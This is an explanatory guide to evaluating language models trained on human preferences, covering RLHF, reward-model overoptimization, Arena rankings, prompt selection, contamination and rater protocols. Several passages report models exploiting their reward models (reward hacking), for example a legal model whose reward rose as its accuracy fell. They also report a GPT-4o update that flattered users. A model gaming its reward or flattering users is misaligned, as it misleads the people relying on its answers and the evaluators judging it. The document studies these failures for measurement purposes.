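# How to evaluate language models trained on human preferences

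## What preference training does and why its results are hard to measure

Preference training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model so that it gives answers people like better. Someone reads two answers to the same request and says which is better, and the training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. The classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Nearly all the assistants people now use have gone through some version of it.

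After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with a governor, a senator and assorted web-page clutter. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same Llama model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his presidency in two sentences and stopped.

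### From example answers to a trained model

Training usually starts with imitation. Developers collect requests with good example answers and train the model to predict those answers piece by piece. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method became standard, used on the order of 10,000 examples for this step. The model can then answer questions in the right form, but it has not yet been trained on which of two decent answers is better.

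Developers collect preferences by having the model write two or more answers to a prompt and asking a person to choose one. Choosing is much easier than writing a good answer, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the label only means that the chosen answer is better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes every answer is wrong.

The developers then fit a reward model to these choices. This is typically a copy of the model from the imitation step, altered to output a single score for any answer. They adjust it until preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. They use a reward model because the last step needs judgments on a huge number of new answers, and, as *Wasserstein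 Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, people cannot supply them fast enough at an affordable price.

In the last step the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process can wander into text that scores well and reads as nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximise

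average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The developer picks β. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer earns a reward of 2, but the new model is 150 times as likely to write it as the old one was. The logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the penalty is 0.5 and the answer counts for 1.5.

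Direct methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (2023), has the same objective but trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

Developers now combine preference training with other methods. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer and assign the reward. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024 with its full training recipe, used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 checkable prompts. NVIDIA kept the two kinds of reward in separate stages for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), with preferences last. Six months later, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it trained the larger model on both at once, scoring each sample with a checking program or a reward model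 as appropriate. It also trained several specialist models, including one for chat, and taught a single final model to match them all. When a model trained this way chats better than its predecessor, the preference data may account for only part of the improvement.

### Three obstacles to measurement

The results of preference training are hard to measure because open-ended requests have no single correct answer to check responses against. The reward used in training only approximates what people want, and it becomes inaccurate when a model is optimized heavily for the reward. Developers also test models with judgments very similar to the ones they used for training.

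One difficulty is the lack of an answer key. Lambert's textbook gives two replies to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation. One is brisk and says to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other is warm and suggests a single run-through and a rest. Neither is incorrect, and no program could mark them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, but admits that open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't. Some developers write rubrics, which break quality into explicit criteria for a language model to assess one at a time. Rubrics make the judgment more orderly but don't remove the need for it, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the result then depends heavily on the quality of the model doing the marking.

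*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard reference on the problems with using a reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. It studies how real quality changes as a model is pushed harder toward a high reward. Asking people at every point would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

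They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the proxy score went on climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With d for the square root of the KL drift, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, the curves they fitted were

best-of-n: R = d(α − β d)

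reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants estimated from the data (this β is unrelated to the one in the penalty above). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, a drift of 4, which is about the drift produced by picking the best of 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000, which is a good reason to take the curve's shape seriously within their setting. Larger proxies and more data both improved the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The drift penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, although they warned that this result might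 depend on their settings.

The experiment's obvious weakness is that it involves no people. In the same year, Anthropic had come closer to real judgments by splitting its human preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. It trained a language model against the first reward model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert distinguishes this sort of failure from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones for the same task. An over-optimised model earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward only approximates what people want.

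Overoptimization also occurs without an explicit reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to direct methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and found that it described them well. More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows like the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so long as M is what limits it. That term rises by only about 40% over this 500-fold range. The formula fitted their main test almost perfectly, but plain log M fitted nearly as well, so the safe conclusion is that the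 gain grows very slowly. They leave tests with human judgments, and with actual training of the language model, to future work.

Depending on where the proxy's errors lie, real quality can rise and then fall during training, improve throughout, or decline from the first step. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant for every answer, which still ranks answers perfectly and does no harm. A legal-reasoning model described in *Better Call Reward* (2026) comes close to the pattern of immediate decline. Between steps 15 and 45 of its training, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. By the end, its answers were longer, with more citations and more legalese, and on a larger set of 320 questions it had lost 141 correct answers and gained 4.

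It is less clear whether stronger models make the problem worse. In a controlled comparison of language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both tiny by present standards, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same drift. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an observation from NVIDIA's practice at a more relevant scale, that larger and more capable models increasingly tend to exploit the reward model, especially a smaller or weaker one. NVIDIA responded by building a bigger reward model out of Ultra itself. Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh human judgments as training proceeds. This slows the decline, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that each round helps less than the one before.

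A rising training reward is not evidence that preference training has succeeded, so evaluators need a separate test. The natural one is to ask people which responses they prefer, but the training signal also came from human preferences.

The most prominent test of this kind is Arena, a public website launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later called LMArena. Visitors give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site's operators turn the votes into a ranking.

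A vote on Arena has the same form as a preference label in a training set, and developers use Arena votes as training data. NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) partly on a published collection of Arena votes, and reused the collection in the preference stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). It also took chat prompts from Arena for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A late training stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super was aimed at chat quality, with Arena-style evaluations given as the example. This is legitimate, since the votes are public and preference training is meant to learn what people like. But a model trained on the preferences of Arena's visitors will do better on Arena than with people whose preferences differ, and the Arena score alone can't show by how much.

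Strong results in preference tests can be misleading. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Arena for a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned to appeal to Arena's voters, with long, excited answers full of emoji. When the model that Meta actually released was ranked later, it placed far lower. In the same month OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users, although users in a trial had preferred it. Thumbs-up clicks had been part of the model's training reward, so the training and the trial both relied on users' approval, and neither caught the problem. Lambert argues more broadly that preference training reliably raises scores on chat tests judged by a language model, but that Arena results and ordinary use don't improve in proportion.

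### What an evaluator may want to know

"Is it better?" can mean several things, and they call for different tests.

The best way to test whether preference training improved a model is to compare the model just before and just after that stage, with everything else the same. In OpenAI's best-known result, raters preferred an InstructGPT model of 1.3 billion parameters to a model of 175 billion without comparable training. Since the preferred model was much smaller, the training is the most likely explanation. Comparing a new release with the previous one gives much weaker evidence, because the two usually differ in many other ways.

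A buyer is more likely to ask whether this model beats a rival. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares DeepSeek's model with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing tasks in Chinese. On 527 requests for reports, DeepSeek's model won 350 comparisons, lost 162 and tied 15. This result is useful to anyone choosing between the two for that job, but it doesn't show which part of DeepSeek's training led to it, or whether either model's reports are fit to send to a client.

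Comparing models cannot show whether any of them is good enough to use, since the better of two bad answers still wins. Judging that requires an outside standard, such as how many wrong refund promises a shop will tolerate from its assistant. Even choosing between two good models may require using them first. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their results on headline benchmarks differed very little. Lambert says in *Lecture 12* that those differences didn't settle which model to use, and that the two were set apart by how they behaved over long tasks and how well they fitted into people's work.

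### The parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation has the same few parts. For example, the shop might want to know whether a round of preference training improved its assistant.

An evaluation needs prompts, perhaps 500 messages from a shop's real customers. If all the messages are about late parcels, the result will apply only to late parcels. It also needs generation settings, which include the instructions placed before each message, the length allowed for an answer, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Changing these settings can change the outcome even if the model stays the same. For example, the developers of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, warn users against always choosing the most likely next word, because their reasoning models perform worse that way. A judge, who may be a customer, a paid rater, an expert or another language model, then compares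 the answers using a stated definition of "better". The shop turns these verdicts into a score, such as the share of comparisons that the new version wins, with a rule for ties. It should report how it did all of this and how much the score might change if it repeated the evaluation.

According to Lambert, a score measures the whole system, of which the model is one part. Two laboratories can run a benchmark of the same name with different prompts, settings and graders, and publish scores that measure meaningfully different things.

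## Choosing the prompts

Before looking for prompts, an evaluator has to define the population, meaning all the requests the result is supposed to cover. This is easy for the shop, because its population is the messages its customers send, and it has them on file. The developer of a general assistant has to work out what people in general ask for, and the available records differ a great deal.

Practical advice is now the largest category of consumer ChatGPT requests at 28.1%, followed by writing at 21%, while coding help accounts for only 4.6%, according to OpenAI data reported in Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). Work requests have fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). Coding requests are far more common on Arena, where they made up 25.78% of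 prompts from mid-2025, compared with 11.65% for creative writing, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

Part of the decline in coding on ChatGPT may come from programmers moving to agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of just replying. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A prompt set drawn from chat logs would miss these tasks, and one drawn from last year's Codex logs would have too few of them.

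What people ask about also changes with the season. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a volunteer panel in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break, so an evaluator who samples prompts only from that period will have too few about schoolwork.

Even the measured mix depends on who sorts the prompts. Arena's operators have a language model label each prompt, and when they replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3 in that job, the share labelled "instruction following" dropped sharply. Their own test of the two labellers shows why. Precision is the share of labelled prompts that deserve the label, recall is the share of deserving prompts that get it, and

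labelled share = true share × recall / precision

The old labeller had a recall of 0.886 and a precision of 0.566, so the share measured with it would be 1.57 times the true share. The new one has a recall of 0.698 and a precision of 0.886, which gives 0.79 times the true share. Switching labellers would therefore halve the reported share even if visitors kept asking the same things.

### Where prompts come from

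Logs of real use are the obvious source of prompts, and the right one for the shop. But they over-represent the people who use the service that collected them. WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT models, covers people who let researchers record their chats. Many of Arena's visitors come to try out models rather than to get something done. Logs also lag behind what models can do, since people mostly ask for things they expect a model to manage. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) suggests that its prompts from WildChat are long partly because one of the models used in WildChat could read long inputs.

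Prompts written specifically for a test tend to be short and tidy. MT-Bench, an early and much-used set, has 80 of them. AlpacaEval pools 805 tasks from several older collections. Lin and colleagues found that these include "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes. The average AlpacaEval request is 165 characters long, compared with 979 in WildBench. Some of that difference may not come from where the prompts were collected, because WildBench also selects for hard requests.

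Experts can write harder prompts, but these are expensive. GPQA, a set of 500 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, cost more than $120,000, or more than $240 a question. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites this cost as a reason to look for other sources of prompts. Expert-written sets, including OpenAI's GDPval, which draws its tasks from professional work, also over-represent problems that can be fully specified in advance and leave out the half-formed questions common in ordinary chat logs.

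People write adversarial prompts to make a model fail. These prompts are useful for finding weaknesses but bad for estimating average performance, because nobody knows how often such requests come up in use. They can also make a comparison unfair: if the writers kept only prompts that model A failed, the test favors model B regardless of which is better overall.

A language model can also write the prompts, which makes rare situations easy to produce and lets the evaluator decide the facts in advance. *FIGS* (2026), a test of whether assistants give in to users who are wrong, has 500 such scenarios, each with a persona and a record of what the user is right and wrong about. Synthetic prompts over-represent the kinds of users that their designers expect and that the model tends to generate. They are most useful when real logs contain too few examples of the situation being tested.

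### Arena-Hard, from 200,000 prompts to 500

Li and colleagues developed BenchBuilder to turn Arena's many visitor prompts into a small test that could stand in for its votes. The method produced Arena-Hard-Auto, a prompt set usually called Arena-Hard.

One study began with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and everything not in English. An embedding model then converted each remaining prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists. A clustering algorithm used these lists to group the prompts into about 4,000 topics.

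Next, GPT-4-Turbo scored each prompt from 0 to 7, giving one point for each of these qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The topic containing "Yo, what up my brother" averaged 2.7, and one on image-processing code averaged 5.5. On 200 prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's labels agreed with the majority vote of three other models 85.6% of the time, though the researchers did not report a check against people.

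The researchers then removed prompts scoring below 6 and topics averaging below 5. In a separate sample of 75,000 Arena prompts labelled by a weaker model, only 17.9% scored 6 or more. More than 500 topics remained, and the researchers picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each. Labelling all 200,000 prompts cost about $500, at 250 tokens a prompt and $10 per million tokens. Using Llama 3 70B instead cost around $45 and gave similar results.

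To check the Arena-Hard prompts, the researchers ran 20 models on them. An automatic judge compared each model's answers with those of an anchor model, GPT-4-0314. The researchers then measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Arena-Hard separated 166 of the 190 pairs (87.4%), while MT-Bench separated 43.

A set of prompts could separate models confidently and still put them in the wrong order, so they also compared the resulting ranking with Arena's. Each pair of models scores +1 if both rankings separate the two and agree on their order, −1 if both separate them but disagree, and 0 otherwise. The average was 90.9% for Arena-Hard and 26.6% for MT-Bench. Spearman correlation showed a much smaller difference, 93.2% against 89.9%, because it compares only the two orders and ignores how uncertain each position is.

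The paper's headline figure, a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, comes from a more closely matched comparison than the 93.2% figure. The human ranking uses only Arena's hard English prompts, and both rankings in the comparison include style control, a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Someone who wants to predict Arena's general English ranking should expect the lower figure.

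Li and colleagues also tried two sets of 500 prompts picked at random from Arena, with one judgment per prompt.

| | Arena-Hard | Random set 1 | Random set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated | 80.5% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| Agreement, counting confidence | 84.2% | 57.5% | 66.1% |
| Spearman correlation | 94.7% | 64.7% | 72.5% |

The random sets separated almost as many pairs, but their rankings matched the voters' much less closely. This is surprising, since a random sample of Arena's prompts should resemble what Arena's visitors voted on more closely than a hand-picked one does. The most likely explanation is that the automatic judge agrees with people better on hard, technical prompts than on greetings and small talk. If so, the result supports using hard, technical prompts with that judge, but it doesn't show that human raters would also do better with them.

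Selecting prompts this way narrows the range of subjects covered. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the seven qualities they select for may favour technical subjects, and Lin and colleagues found that over 57% of the prompts in Arena-Hard involve coding and debugging.

### WildBench keeps the mix

WildBench starts from the million WildChat conversations and also selects for difficult tasks, but it filters less strictly. Lin and colleagues removed requests under 10 or over 3,000 tokens, as well as conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than five turns. They kept only the last conversation from each device so that a few heavy users could not dominate the set. Three models rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers removed a task only if all three rated it easy or very easy. They then sampled 1,500 tasks, keeping the categories in roughly their original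 proportions, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024.

WildBench's pairwise scores have a correlation of 0.98 with Arena's ranking of the top models on hard tasks, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. This difference can't be attributed to the prompts alone, because WildBench also judges responses differently, using a checklist for each task and three anchor models. If your users don't mostly write code, the mix of tasks WildBench preserves is a better reason to choose it than the higher correlation.

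### How the mix decides the ranking

Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of writing prompts and 45% of coding prompts. If w is the share of writing, A's overall win rate is

60w + 45(1 − w) = 45 + 15w

in per cent. An even mix gives 52.5%, and A wins. If four fifths of the prompts are coding, A gets 48% and loses. The two models tie when exactly a third of the prompts are writing.

Real prompt mixes fall on both sides of that line. The last two rows below use the writing and coding shares that OpenAI and Arena reported, and exclude all other prompts.

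| Prompts | Writing share of the two | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 52.5% |
| Four fifths coding | 20% | 48.0% |
| ChatGPT consumers | 82% | 57.3% |
| Arena visitors, mid-2025 | 31% | 49.7% |

The comparison is rough, because Arena's category covers only creative writing and ChatGPT's is broader. But A would be the clear choice for the first group of people and slightly behind for the second, even though neither model changed.

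Something similar happened with two real models in late 2025. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares scores on general prompts with scores on the hardest prompts from expert users. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were nearly level on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts they scored 1545 and 1440, which means Claude Opus 4.5 should win about 65% of the votes that aren't ties. Here the voters changed along with the prompts, so some of the shift may reflect what experts like in an answer.

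The remedy is to report each category separately and to state the weights behind any overall score, so that readers with different needs can use their own.

### Predicting the winner for each prompt

Ranking models separately for each topic takes a lot of votes. A stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, and questions about the database language SQL make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. Arena would therefore have to collect between half a million and a million votes in total to rank models on SQL alone. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training a language model to read a prompt and predict how every other model would rank on it.

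They took small existing models, removed the part that produces words, and put in a layer that outputs one Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models. For a prompt z, the predicted chance that model B beats model A is

P(B beats A | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_B(z) − θ_A(z))))

where θ_A(z) and θ_B(z) are the two models' scores on that prompt. An ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which the scores are the same for every prompt. Training used up to 1.5 million Arena votes and adjusted the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

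Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on 41,507 held-out comparisons among 34 models. They measured log loss, which is lower when a predictor gives more probability to what voters chose. The ordinary leaderboard did somewhat better than giving every outcome equal odds. The best prompt-by-prompt predictor improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. An overall ranking is evidently a rather weak predictor of which model will win on a particular prompt.

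The researchers also used the predictor as a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. Over 8,616 new comparisons on Arena, all four sizes of router beat Gemini-exp-1206, the best single model available to them. The top router scored 1389 and Gemini scored 1364, a gap that amounts to winning about 54% of decided votes. That router was the second smallest of the four, which the researchers attributed to chance. On LiveBench, a test with checkable answers, the largest router scored 59.3 and the best single model 59.2. So using the predictions on unfamiliar questions did not lower the score, but the router's advantage nearly disappeared.

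An evaluator can combine the predictions over any list of prompts. In tests on Chinese and mathematics, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one from direct votes. The win probability is the right quantity to average. Suppose model A has a 99% chance of beating model B on one prompt and a 20% chance on each of two others. A should win 46% of the time. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 65%, which would wrongly make A the winner.

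The shop could thus get a predicted ranking from a few hundred customer messages, with no new votes. The ranking would reflect the tastes of Arena's visitors, and it could not include the shop's own new version because Arena has no votes for it. The checks on Chinese and mathematics also cover only large categories, and there is no comparable check for rare ones.

### Picking prompts that tell models apart

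Human votes cost money, and many are ties. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), Boubdir, Kim and colleagues asked whether an evaluator could identify in advance the prompts that would produce a clear preference. They drew 100 prompts from each of five datasets and had pairs of models answer them. They then sorted the prompts by how different the two answers were, using measures based on the probabilities each model had assigned to the tokens of its own answer. Up to ten people then judged the answers in each experiment.

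The method worked well for comparing two sizes of the same model. For the 3- and 11-billion-parameter versions of Google's Flan-T5, the top fifth of prompts produced 54% fewer ties than a random selection. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22%. When Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly, one measure cut ties by only about 10%, and the other, which had done best within each family, slightly increased them. Models from different families tie less often to begin with. All the models are old and weak by present standards, and the method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

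Sorting the prompts saves votes that would have gone to ties. If model A wins 200 of 1,000 prompts, model B wins 100, and 700 are ties, only the 300 decided prompts help show which model is better. An evaluator who could identify them beforehand would need less than a third of the votes. In the study, a random 30% of the prompts put the wrong model ahead in both comparisons between models of the same family, while the sorted prompts gave the right order early on.

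Keeping only the prompts on which the answers differ most changes what the average win rate means. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 55% over all 1,000 prompts but 67% over the 300 decided ones. A buyer who reads "A wins two times out of three" will overestimate the benefit, because on most requests the two answers are equally good. The ranking of models can also change if the prompts that remain are mainly of one kind, such as coding. Boubdir and colleagues warn about this bias, and recommend their method for deciding what to judge first on a limited budget, not for discarding prompts.

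Survey statisticians have a standard correction, which is to select unevenly but with known probabilities and then weight the results back. Take a pool of 10,000 prompts. The evaluator picks 400 of the 2,000 with the most different answers and 100 of the other 8,000. If A wins 65% of the first group and 50% of the second, the plain average over the 500 is 62%. Weighted by the size of each group in the pool, it is

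0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 50% = 53%

This is an estimate for the original population, but it is less precise than 500 votes would suggest because 100 prompts now carry 80% of the weight. If the only question is which model wins when their answers clearly differ, the first group's 65% is enough, provided it is reported as the win rate on those prompts only.

### Duplicates, conversations and languages

Repeated prompts make a test look bigger than it is. If 500 prompts include 100 copies of others, the evaluator has 400 independent requests, and a confidence interval that assumes 500 will be too narrow. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* looked for duplicates among 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024, using embeddings to catch prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Variations of "hi" made up 2.1% of the data, about 7,500 comparisons. Visitors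 also like to try known trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", especially when a new model comes out. Many other repeats came from one person trying the same prompt on several pairs of models. Removing same-day repeats by the same user raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%.

How similar two prompts must be to count as duplicates is a judgment call. Arena's analysts chose a similarity cut-off of 0.7 and Lin and colleagues chose 0.9, each after looking at examples, but they used different embedding models. Removing duplicates also slightly changes the population of prompts. If a tenth of the shop's customers ask where their parcel is, that question should keep a tenth of the weight, even if the evaluator tests only one wording of it.

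Conversations are harder to sample than single requests, because each answer affects what the user says next. About 18% of Arena's prompts in mid-2025 came from multi-turn conversations. Arena-Hard leaves these conversations out. WildBench includes up to four earlier turns from the log and tests only the next answer. This gives every model the same starting point, but another model wrote the earlier answers.

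Testing only first replies can affect the result. In 2025 Arena began letting visitors continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that both received the winning answer as context. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models won less often in these later rounds, and that the drop was smaller when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often in later rounds. A test of first replies would therefore overrate Gemini relative to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for people who have long conversations.

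Another option is to simulate the user. In *FIGS*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays every user, following a plan that sets what the user wants in each of five turns but leaves the wording open. The tested model's replies can then affect later user messages, as they would in real use. However, changing the simulator could change the scores.

Slightly more than half of Arena's recent prompts are in English, and the rest are in over 100 languages, but Arena-Hard and WildBench are English only. Translating their prompts would still leave a test of the subjects that English speakers ask about. It is better to build the test from real chats in the target language, as *Prosa* (2026) does for Brazilian Portuguese.

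### Contamination

A prompt set becomes less useful once its contents get into training data. If the test has an answer key, a model can memorise the answers. Open-ended prompts have no key, but a developer can still train on them, along with answers that judges are known to like. For example, training on Arena conversations raises a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, whose prompts also come from Arena visitors.

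The usual check is to search the training data for test prompts. Tülu 3 did this before training. It counted a prompt as found if more than half of its tokens lay in stretches of at least eight consecutive tokens shared with a single training example. Several popular open training sets contained parts of popular tests, which can happen without anyone cheating. UltraFeedback, a preference collection, overlapped with the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, Evol-CodeAlpaca with the programming test HumanEval, and NuminaMath with the mathematics test MATH. WildChat contained prompts from safety tests, probably because its users had pasted in well-known tricks for getting round a model's restrictions.

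Arena's analysts found that less than 1% of visitors' prompts appeared in popular benchmarks. They also found that about 75% of a typical day's prompts were unlike any from earlier days. A model therefore can't do well on Arena just by having seen the questions, but it can still learn what kinds of questions visitors ask.

Searches for overlap between test prompts and training data miss rewritten items. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang et al., 2023) showed that paraphrasing or translating test questions was enough to get them past the standard searches, and that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the rewritten questions scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests. Embeddings can catch some paraphrases, but they also flag prompts that merely share a subject. Outsiders can't search at all if the developer keeps the training data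 private.

An outsider can build a second set of prompts from newer logs by the same procedure. If a model does worse relative to other models on the new set than on the old one, contamination is a likely cause. The comparison has to be with other models because the new prompts may be harder for all of them. An automated procedure like BenchBuilder makes building a second set affordable.

Lin and colleagues released two versions of WildBench within three months, using different batches of conversations, and arranged with WildChat's maintainers to leave the test tasks out of the public collection. Scores from different versions aren't comparable until someone runs the old models again. When the prompts are hidden, outsiders can't check them for errors or a lopsided mix, and anyone who tests a commercial model through its provider's servers still has to send the provider the prompts.

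## How people compare two answers

Once the shop has its 500 customer messages, it can have the old and new versions of its assistant answer each one and ask people which answer is better. How it asks will affect the results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT, which is the usual historical model for these comparisons. Later studies have made several of the steps more rigorous.

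### The protocol, step by step

The evaluator starts by recruiting and training raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a test of their ability to spot harmful answers and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. They wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. This training helps raters apply one standard, but that standard is partly the researchers' own. The shop should therefore recruit customers and tell them little if it wants to know which answers its customers like, but it needs trained staff to judge which answers follow its refund policy.

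Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, because a famous name could sway them. Arena shows the names only after the vote. Visitors can still ask a model what it is, so the site also filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares AI answers with answers that people posted on a real platform, and also hides vote counts, dates and authors' names from raters.

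The software should decide at random which answer goes on the left. If raters can't choose between the answers in 30 of 100 comparisons, and click the left one in 60% of those cases, a model that always appears on the left wins 18 of the 30 instead of 15. Its win rate rises by three percentage points only because of its position. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, shuffled the order separately for each rater. That is safer than using one random order per item, because raters who see the same order and share a habit of clicking left will seem to agree.

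Comparisons also depend on how the question is worded. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. When a user asks for something dangerous, those two instructions can produce opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers. The researchers also dropped a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate about how someone might use the answer. They replaced it with more concrete questions, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. Raters still sometimes had to guess what the customer wanted, because they had not written the prompts themselves.

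An evaluator can ask for an overall preference, for judgments on separate criteria, or for both. Ouyang and colleagues collected overall preferences, along with a quality grade from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no judgments on each answer. The yes-or-no judgments helped explain the preferences. For instance, on tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. But most of the other problems were too rare to show a difference between the models.

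Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, compared 28 models in a study called HUMAINE. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, report that participants declared a tie 10% of the time when they picked an overall winner and 65% of the time when they compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, probably because few everyday conversations test a model's ethics. Anyone who wants to compare models on safety therefore needs prompts that raise safety questions, as well as asking raters to judge safety. Separate criteria can still be informative when they distinguish between models. For example, xAI's Grok 3 came second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style.

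The response options matter as much as the question. Under forced choice, raters must choose one of the two answers. Suppose the shop's new version is noticeably better on 30 of 100 messages, the old version is better on 10, and raters see no difference on the other 60. If they split those 60 evenly, forced choice gives the new version a win rate of 60%. With a tie button, the result is 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties. The new version is ahead in both results, but the shop can see only from the second that most customers wouldn't notice the change.

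A plain tie button doesn't distinguish pairs of good answers from pairs of bad ones. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, separated these cases when they tested models trained to answer in line with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Their raters could choose "tie" only if both answers were of similarly high quality, and "both fail" if neither addressed the prompt adequately or both contained critical errors. Arena has had a "both are bad" button since April 2023. Unlike the other options, this one requires raters to compare the answers with some standard of what is acceptable.

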